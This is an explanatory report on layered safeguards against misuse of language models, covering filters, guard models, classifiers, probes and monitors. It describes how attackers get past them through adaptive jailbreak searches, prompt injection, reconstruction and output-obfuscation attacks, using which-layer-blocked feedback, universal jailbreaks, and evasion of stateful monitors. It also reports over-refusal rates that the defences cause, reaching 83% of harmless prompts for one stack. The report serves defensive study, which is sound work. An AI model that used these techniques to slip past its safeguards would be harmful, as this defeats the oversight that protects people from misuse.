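Rules and language models probably overlap less because the rules match characters, while the models respond to what the action would do. The rules are still not a strong layer, since they missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they were not written for, such as cloud services. An attacker who has read the rules could also phrase an action so that none of them matches, which nobody tried in this test. The joint figure of 1.3% rests on only seven actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

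Testing a layer by itself can give a misleading idea of what it adds. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But every combination of three judges had already caught all the actions that the new rules caught, so they made no difference to the system as a whole.

The result also depends on what counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action, and 9.8% if there is no reviewer. Changing this rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

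### Seven layers around a chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven layers around Vicuna, a small open model, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The layers included a perplexity filter, a guard model, two activation probes and an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. An automated search produced fluent attacks tailored to each defence.

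The attacks succeeded 74% of the time without any defence and 3% of the time against the guard model alone. Against all seven layers together they succeeded 2% of the time, and the difference between 3% and 2% is too small to distinguish from chance. Five of the other six layers had no measurable effect by themselves.

Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard to see how the weaker layers combined. They first attacked each of the six remaining layers separately. 47% of requests succeeded against all six, so they predicted the same rate for the combined stack. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% succeeded. The best single layer had let through 65%, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

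Luck in the attack's search probably explains part of this gap. Two runs of the same attack against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them. By the joint-miss formula, both runs would succeed on only about 67%. An operator who attacks each layer separately and then counts the overlap will therefore credit the layers with some attack failures that were due to chance.

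False positives rose much more than protection did. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. The undefended model refused 8% of them, the system with only the guard refused 26%, and the seven-layer stack refused 83%. When each layer was tested by itself, at least one layer refused 60% of the prompts. The stack refused more because some layers change how the model generates its reply, and in combination they caused refusals that no single layer had caused. These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, but with this stack the operator would have to accept many more refusals of harmless requests for very little extra protection.

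The guard's own strength also depended on the attack. A different automated attack succeeded against it 19% of the time, rather than 3%, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a developer changed the arrangement of layers in response to testing. In the January 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues placed one classifier before the model and another after it. They built both from a written list of rules, or "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content. For chemistry, the permitted side includes explaining school-level material, and the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Training then works as follows:

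1. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category in the rules.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. An automated red-teaming system writes further attacks.
4. The developers add a large collection of ordinary harmless text, to keep false positives down.
5. They fine-tune the two classifiers on the result.

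The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, whether the whole reply will be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply at once. The developers tried to make each layer cover a known gap in the other. For example, the output classifier does not receive the prompt, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up a code for the reply.

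Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. The prototype went through the bounty programme, which involved thousands of hours of human testing. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real service.

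The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. To reduce false positives, the developers described many more kinds of permitted content, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. In automated tests with new attacks, the classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The evidence for this practical version comes from automated attacks, because the human testing was done on a system that was too strict to deploy.

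In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model in a challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reported that a participant passed all eight within six days. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated combined 3,700 hours, but nobody had yet found one jailbreak that worked on every level. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme for the first-generation system had produced one universal jailbreak.

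Independence also matters when an attacker needs help with a long series of steps. Sharma and colleagues considered an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step. If a project needs detailed answers to all ten of its steps, and the successes are independent, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting them all. With a universal jailbreak, the successes are no longer independent and the attacker's odds are much better.

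### Two weaknesses and the exchange classifier

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that could defeat the 2025 system. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request among harmless material and the model puts it back together, so the input classifier may fail to flag the prompt. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply so that it seems harmless to anyone who has not read the prompt.

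Both attacks exploit the division between the classifiers. Each classifier could work well on its own half of the exchange and still miss harm that is visible only in the full exchange. Another filter that read only the prompt or only the reply would have left the same gap.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model generates them. This also helps against reconstruction, because a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put it together.

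For comparison, the researchers built a new version of the two-classifier system and had people attack both it and the exchange classifier. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions) in 695,000 queries to the two-classifier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

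The new design had fewer classifiers but seemed to resist attacks better. It also needed 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

### Why a cascade is a different kind of layering

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce this overhead, with a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the main one.

A cascade combines its layers in the opposite way from an ordinary stack. In a stack, any layer can block an attack by itself, so an attack has to get past all of them. In a cascade, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attack needs to fool only one. The share of attacks missed is

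P(cascade misses) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss).

The table shows what happens when each layer alone misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Each column applies the same correlation to the misses and to the false positives.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Errors on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack: attacks missed | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Cascade: attacks missed | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
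| Stack: false positives | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Cascade: false positives | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

A stack of independent layers misses fewer attacks but accumulates false positives, while a cascade reduces false positives but accumulates missed attacks. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, a stack catches fewer attacks than it would with independent layers. A cascade catches more, because its two stages then lose the same attacks instead of different ones.

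Designers limit the extra misses by setting the first stage's threshold very low. If the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses at most 11%. The first stage will then flag many harmless exchanges, but this only adds work for the second. Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, and it passed about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

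If the main classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33. Running the main classifier on 10% of traffic adds 0.1, for a total of 0.43, about 77% of it from the first stage. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade reduced computation to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

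### Adding a probe

The final version, published in January 2026, uses an activation probe as the first stage. For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines its score with that of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1. The combined score is 1.2, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier alone would allow it. With a probe score of 1.5, the combined score would be about 0.4 and the exchange would pass. A second stage that used only the classifier's score would discard the probe's evidence.

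Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make fairly different mistakes. The combination stopped more recorded attacks, with less computation, than a combination of two ordinary classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. This fits Yang's finding that components that work differently overlap less.

Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. However, one probe tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked none of 100 prompts that an automated attack had optimised against the Vicuna stack, even though it distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Their probe read a single layer of a small model, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer and was trained on many disguised attacks, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, it shows why an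 operator should test a probe against attackers who can adapt to it.

### Did each new version really do better?

The table compares the four systems from the human tests by Cunningham and colleagues. The compute figures are relative to the rebuilt two-classifier system. The last column gives a 95% Poisson interval, the range of true rates consistent with the number of vulnerabilities found, assuming testers find them independently and at a constant rate.

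| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

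The final system needs less than a twentieth of the computation of the two-classifier system, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for better protection is much weaker, since the intervals for all four systems overlap. At the original system's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as favourable to the final system as 13 to one would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems combined. If these were as vulnerable as the original, a gap at least that favourable to them would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably better than the original, but the counts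 are not enough to rank them against each other.

Even these calculations somewhat understate the uncertainty. A tester may spend thousands of queries refining one idea, so the queries are far from independent, and one very skilled tester could change the count. The test conditions also differed. The original system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect the difference in models to matter little because the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. For the last two systems, they also raised the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers the old questions and marking criteria to practise on. These changes probably made testing more effective, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are.

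A count from one group of testers is also weak evidence about attackers with other skills or tools. For example, the table does not include the universal jailbreaks that experts found for the two-stage cascade, because those experts worked outside the bounty.

Most of the drop in refusals came before the researchers added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025, a reduction of 87%. But the rebuilt two-classifier system, whose threshold the researchers had set more carefully, already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

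The report that no universal jailbreak had succeeded against the final system soon stopped being true of this kind of defence. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) described a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* later tested this attack on 25 harmful biology prompts with three Claude models. The attack got past the classifier then in service between 92% and 100% of the time and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. The test covered only a biology classifier and one very strong attack, but it shows that a low rate of discovery by human testers may be a poor guide to what an automated search can find.

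### An attack on one layer at a time

Anthropic's classifiers are private, so outsiders cannot inspect them. The research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute therefore built their own layered defence to study openly. Their system, described in *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), places an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

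They compared several guard models in these positions. The best was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model from Google, with a few labelled examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, a guard that Google made by fine-tuning the same model. With Gemma 2 as both classifiers, three standard attacks each had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests about weapons. An attack succeeded on a request if any one of its many attempts worked.

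The researchers then developed an attack that targets the layers one at a time. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests, and the final runs cost about $1,000 in computing. They also developed an attack on a different pipeline that they controlled and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests.

| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Three standard attacks | 0% |
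| Attack designed for the layers, with feedback about which one blocked | 71% |
| Attack prepared on another pipeline | 33% |

The 33% result for the transferred attack relied partly on access that a real outsider would not have. To save time, the researchers chose the strongest candidates by testing them on the target's filters separately. They expect an attacker could make the same choice by testing candidates on the complete system, but they did not try this.

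The thresholds favoured the defenders, because they let the pipeline refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than a commercial service could accept. But the classifiers were small and had not been trained on the kind of varied, artificial attacks that Anthropic uses. The output classifier also checked the reply only once it was complete. The researchers say that their transferred attack would not have worked against a classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it.

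The layers did give some protection, because the tailored attack succeeded less often against the pipeline than the best standard attack did against Qwen3 with no filters. But the 0% success rate of standard attacks did not show that the pipeline was safe in general, because those attacks were not designed to get past both the filters and the model.

The researchers developed this attack against classifiers based on Qwen3, and it still worked on another company's classifiers, which had much more detailed instructions. This transfer is another sign of overlap, like the earlier attack on MagNet's unseen autoencoders.

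### Why the system should not reveal which layer blocked a query

The 71% depended on the attacker knowing which layer had stopped each attempt. This information greatly reduces how much the attacker has to search, even if the layers are completely independent.

Suppose an attack has two parts, one to get past the input filter and one to get past the output filter. The attacker has 1,000 candidates for each part, and only one of each works. If the system reveals only that a query failed, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs. If it reveals which filter blocked the query, the attacker can find each part separately, in at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 tries.

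If the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt, extra layers add protection instead of multiplying it. For L layers with N candidates each, the maximum number of tries falls from N^L to N × L. With 1,000 candidates per layer, a third layer would raise the maximum from 2,000 to 3,000, compared with a rise from a million to a billion if the system revealed nothing.

At 10,000 queries a day, a million tries would take 100 days, whereas 2,000 would take less than five hours. The longer search also gives the operator many more blocked queries to notice, and more time to suspend the account or repair the filter. Attackers could usually shorten both searches by not trying candidates in random order, but they would still benefit from solving each part separately.

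The gap between 71% and 33% cannot be attributed to this information alone, because the two attacks also differed in how much access they had to the target's filters during development. The problem also existed outside the test pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues report that the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from other signs. They found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking their components separately.

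Their advice to operators follows from these results:

- Make every refusal look the same, whether it comes from a filter or from the model. One way is to have the protected model write all of them.
- Make every refusal take about the same time. The system can do this by running the remaining stages even after an early one has flagged the query.
- Keep the filters, and models closely related to them, out of public releases and public moderation services.
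- Train filters on private data, so that they differ from any substitute an attacker could practise on.
- Test the whole system with attacks designed for its layers, as *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the team's shorter account of the work, also recommends.

Running the remaining stages adds little computation when blocks are rare. If the system blocks one query in 1,000, only that query needs the extra work. This advice is harder to combine with a cascade, which saves computation by skipping the second stage for most traffic and may therefore respond at a different speed when a query looks suspicious.

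Uniform refusals also make the service less helpful to honest users. When Claude Fable 5 diverts a question, it shows a notice that helps a biology student understand why the answer has changed, but an attacker can learn from the same notice that a classifier intervened. An operator can keep much of the benefit by telling users that a safeguard applied, but not whether it reacted to the prompt or the reply.

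## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

A filter that stops nearly every attack from a published list may stop very few once the attacker can revise a failed prompt and try again. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve defences this way and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. A filter with much less computing power than the model it protects also faces a theoretical limit on what it can catch. Operators can still make attacks slower and more expensive, for example by checking replies as well as prompts and limiting how often anyone can try.

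### Why a fixed list gives flattering results

A fixed list of attacks usually contains ones that worked on some earlier model, and each is tried only once. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much this matters. They ran 300 prompts from a standard collection of harmful requests against two small open models, then let an attacking language model make up to ten attempts at each request.

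All of the defences leave the model's weights unchanged. One adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests. Another marks the user's text as data, which is meant to stop the model from following instructions in it. The layered defence does both and has the model reread its reply before releasing it. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed list | Qwen2.5 7B, ten tries | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed list | Llama 3.1 8B, ten tries |
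|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's text | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed list is also a poor guide to which defence to choose. The reminder and the marking look equally good on the list, but an attacker with ten tries beats the marking almost twice as often as the reminder.

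Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra tries, and little from reading the replies. In a test on 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 11 with the fixed list, on 41 with ten tries but no sight of the replies, and on 48 when it could read them. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. The earlier advice to hide which layer blocked a query still applies, because it concerns searches with thousands of queries, where knowing which layer to work on saves far more effort.

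A filter tuned on known attacks is especially likely to look better than it is. Engineers often keep updating such a filter until it blocks the attacks they have, so a low success rate for those attacks mostly reflects the tuning. Even a test on held-back examples can mislead if they come from the same collections as the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Their AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points (out of 100) higher on unseen examples from the same datasets than on a dataset left out of training entirely, because the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. The attacks in the left-out datasets were not designed to beat these probes, so a determined attacker could lower their performance further.

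### The study of twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks were automated searches, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the automated attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring.

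Four of the defences were filters. The table shows how well they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

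| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries needed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The search beat three of the filters at least 90% of the time. It beat PIGuard less often, 71% of the time, but with PIGuard the agent completed only about half as many of the user's tasks. PIGuard blocked the fixed template every time, so testing it with only that template would have been misleading. The researchers gave the search the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker would often lack.

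Defences trained into the model failed too. The attack success rate was 100% against both Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, and StruQ, which defends against prompt injection. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search raised this to 96%. MetaSecAlign did much better in the earlier comparison with RETA, but that test used a much smaller model and different attacks. Nasr and colleagues attribute the three failures to training on attacks prepared in advance. The adversarial training that has worked for images instead generates new attacks against the model as its weights change.

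In their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the search always beat the undefended model, with a median of 14 queries per successful attack. MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of the same model, lowered the success rate to 96% and raised the median to 37 queries. Putting the PIGuard filter in front of the original model gave a success rate of 61% and a median of 45 queries, and using both defences together gave 64% and 93 queries. Adding the training to the filter therefore roughly doubled the number of queries a typical successful attack needed, but did not lower the success rate.

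On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The gap is probably due more to the number of people trying than to the skill of a typical participant. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

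Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors "useful—but limited". Detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Stacking several of them didn't solve the problem, much as combining weak detectors had failed for images in 2017.

Models have improved since then, but adaptive search still works. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that the older fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They had a group of cooperating AI agents search, across 100 scenarios, for prompt injections that would make a model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording a health measurement while booking a tutor. The agents had some success against every model tested, and more capable attackers did better. The researchers had switched off the filters around the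 Gemini models, so these results concern the models alone.

### The theoretical limit

Better training data might fix the failures above. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether there are attacks that no efficient input filter could catch, however well its developers trained it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some prompts make the model produce harmful output.
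2. Ordinary users send a great variety of harmless prompts.
3. The filter has to let nearly all of those harmless prompts through.
4. The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights or internal workings. Its developers may have trained it by querying the model.
5. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

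The steps of solving a time-lock puzzle have to happen one after another, so adding processors doesn't help. A model that can perform a billion steps can solve a billion-step puzzle, but a filter limited to ten million steps cannot. Cryptographers have not proved that such puzzles exist, but they have designed several based on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

From these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell those prompts from harmless ones. Let D be the filter, G the source of harmless prompts and G′ the source of harmful ones. The theorem says that

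Pr[D passes a prompt from G] ≈ Pr[D passes a prompt from G′],

where the difference is too small to be useful. A filter that passes 99.9% of harmless prompts must then pass about 99.9% of these harmful ones. The operator can block more of them only by blocking harmless prompts at the same rate.

The fourth premise is realistic because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would roughly double the cost of the service. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the operator could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

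The argument's weakest point is that its proof constructs a model to recognise and solve the hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular commercial model has this weakness, or how common such prompts would be. They reply that a filter imposed by an outsider, such as a regulator who can't inspect the model, has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator but a weaker one for a developer, who only needs to protect a model they know well.

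*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) demonstrates that attackers can exploit such a gap in computing power against filters in production.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues' revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also reports that 34% of a public set of jailbreaks got past one guard model and 79% got past another. These figures add little support for the theorem, because the guards could have made ordinary mistakes on prompts they had enough computing power to analyse.

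### Checking replies and reading activations

One response to the theorem is to check what the model writes. Once the model has solved a puzzle and answered the request inside it, the harm may be easy to see. Ball and colleagues prove in a second theorem that output filters can fail even with more computing power than the model, but the theorem assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise in time. Their example is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

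In the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, the output check lowered the attack success rate more than a second input defence did. On Qwen with the fixed list, the rate was 20.3% with the user's text marked, 18.3% with the reminder added, and 9.7% with the output check added as well. The check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. However, it depends on the model recognising harm in its own writing, and an attacker given ten tries still beat the full system on 45% of requests.

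An earlier version of the defence shows the danger of relying on an input filter to decide which prompts need protection. It used a classifier to score each prompt and applied its protections only to those that looked risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested output checks on the narrower task of stopping a model from revealing secrets in its instructions, such as an access code. Their automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and learned from the replies. Of the protected systems, the one with an input filter was the first to have a critical leak, in round 39. An initial trial of 25 rounds had found only lesser leaks. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions allowed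 no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks.

That perfect score was almost guaranteed because the filter looked for the same things the researchers counted as leaks. A reply counted only if it repeated a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words from the instructions. One that conveyed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several members of the team work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. An exact-match check is still sensible for passwords, but it can't recognise dangerous advice, which has no fixed wording.

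Another response is to use an activation probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the efficiency of probes as central to proposals for low-compute filters against misuse. A probe uses the model's internal workings, which the fourth premise rules out, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes, but attackers can adapt to them too. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two evasive kinds, but only 65% of variants chosen to give the probe a low score. A probe on a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive variants. Against another kind of evasion, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless reply in the comparison, so it was not distinguishing between them.

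### How much repeated tries help

If an attack has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who can make 1,000 tries has a 1 − 0.999^1000 chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%. With a limit of 20 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. To get the same 2% against 1,000 tries, the operator would have to improve the system until only one try in 50,000 succeeded. For an operator who has already fixed the obvious weaknesses, limiting attempts may be much easier.

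Even repeating a plain request can work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and used a language model to judge the answers. None of the requests was judged successful with one answer each, but half were with 100 answers each. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may be lower.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which is rarely quite right. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later tries, so the formula can underestimate the risk. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, long periods with little or no leakage ended in a sudden breakthrough, so a success rate measured during the quiet period would have greatly understated the risk.

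The formula can also overestimate the risk, because some requests are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance of success vary between requests. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance per try and the other nine can never succeed. The average chance per try is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries only about 10% of requests will have succeeded, while the simple formula gives 63%. After 20 tries the difference is small, 1.8% against 2%.

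The results for Qwen show the same pattern. The simple formula, applied to the fixed-list rates, predicts that ten tries would succeed on 98% of requests without a defence and 64% with the layered defence, but the actual figures were 74% and 45%. A success rate from single attempts is not enough to work out what 1,000 tries would achieve, so an operator who wants to know would need to test with many tries.

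A query limit has to be low to stop a capable automated search. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the four filters in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 21 and 46 queries, depending on the filter. A limit of 20 queries would have stopped at least half of those searches, while a limit of 100 would have stopped no more than half.

### Banning accounts

An operator can limit attempts by suspending accounts that trigger the filter too often. As the earlier example of rare attacks showed, suspending an account after one block would punish many harmless users. Waiting for several blocks makes such mistakes much less likely. Suppose the operator suspends any account with ten blocks in 30 days. Someone who sends 50 harmless queries a day through a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate will average 1.5 blocks in that time. If the errors occur at random, only about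 four such users in a million will reach ten. An attacker whose prompts the filter blocks 95% of the time will typically reach ten blocks after ten or eleven tries.

But the filter's errors fall more often on people whose legitimate questions resemble forbidden ones. If it wrongly blocks 2% of a biologist's questions, the same rule will almost certainly suspend the biologist within the month. The operator needs an appeals process or a separate arrangement for people in such fields.

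The attacker can also open more accounts. With a limit of 20 tries per account, 1,000 tries take 50 accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Requiring a payment card or proof of identity makes that harder but also deters some honest users.

### Linking attempts across accounts

An operator can look for similar queries across the whole service to catch an attacker who uses many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks divided into innocent-looking tasks and spread over several accounts. The monitor groups similar conversations as they arrive and has a language model judge them together when a group looks suspicious enough. This added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts during two months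 of testing by six people who could see how it worked, because the testers reused variations of the same prompts under different accounts.

The new monitor was moderately better than an ordinary one. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of attack campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, while the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The new monitor did better when there were only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. A real service may have thousands, so the monitor could perform worse there than in either test.

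Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted this monitor to stop automated searches for jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary filter judges each query separately.
2. The monitor compares the query's embedding with those of earlier queries and adds the query to the most similar group. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
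3. When a group contains five queries, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether they look like an attack.
4. If they do, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into the group.

A search that keeps changing one prompt slightly soon fills a group and gets blocked. In tests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, got 77% of the harmful requests past the ordinary filter and none past the monitor. For another automated attack, the share that got through fell from 80% to 9%.

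The drawback was that the false positive rate rose from 0.35% to 3.5%. Out of a million harmless queries a day, the monitor would block 35,000 instead of 3,500. Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues redesigned to evade the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of requests. With so many false positives, such a monitor would be better suited to selecting accounts for human review than to blocking queries automatically.

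### Raising the cost of an attack

Most of these measures make attacks harder but not impossible. Whether that is good enough depends on what the defence is for. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources because they were more interested in whether each defence could be broken than in how much effort it took. By their standard, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics cards is not secure in the way that good encryption is.

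*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. A hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much work it takes to get past them, and uses the estimate to model how many people would give up. If only one would-be attacker in 50 is willing to do the work, a safeguard that anyone could eventually beat still stops the other 49. The developer updates the estimate while the system is in service, so a newly discovered jailbreak raises the estimated risk.

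This approach suits filters better than demanding perfection, but the estimates can quickly go out of date. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable AI makes automated attacks stronger. Some attacks already take little effort. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card.

Sharing also reduces the effort per user. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and 1,000 people use it, the effort averages six minutes each. The operator can keep that average high by blocking the jailbreak before it spreads. If only ten people have used it by then, the average is ten hours.

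## How do deployed systems score in outside tests?

Outside tests find very large differences between developers. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading systems for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found dozens for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of under $300 each. Other testers rank some systems quite differently, and few can tell how much of a system's resistance comes from its filters.

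### What a whole-system test measures

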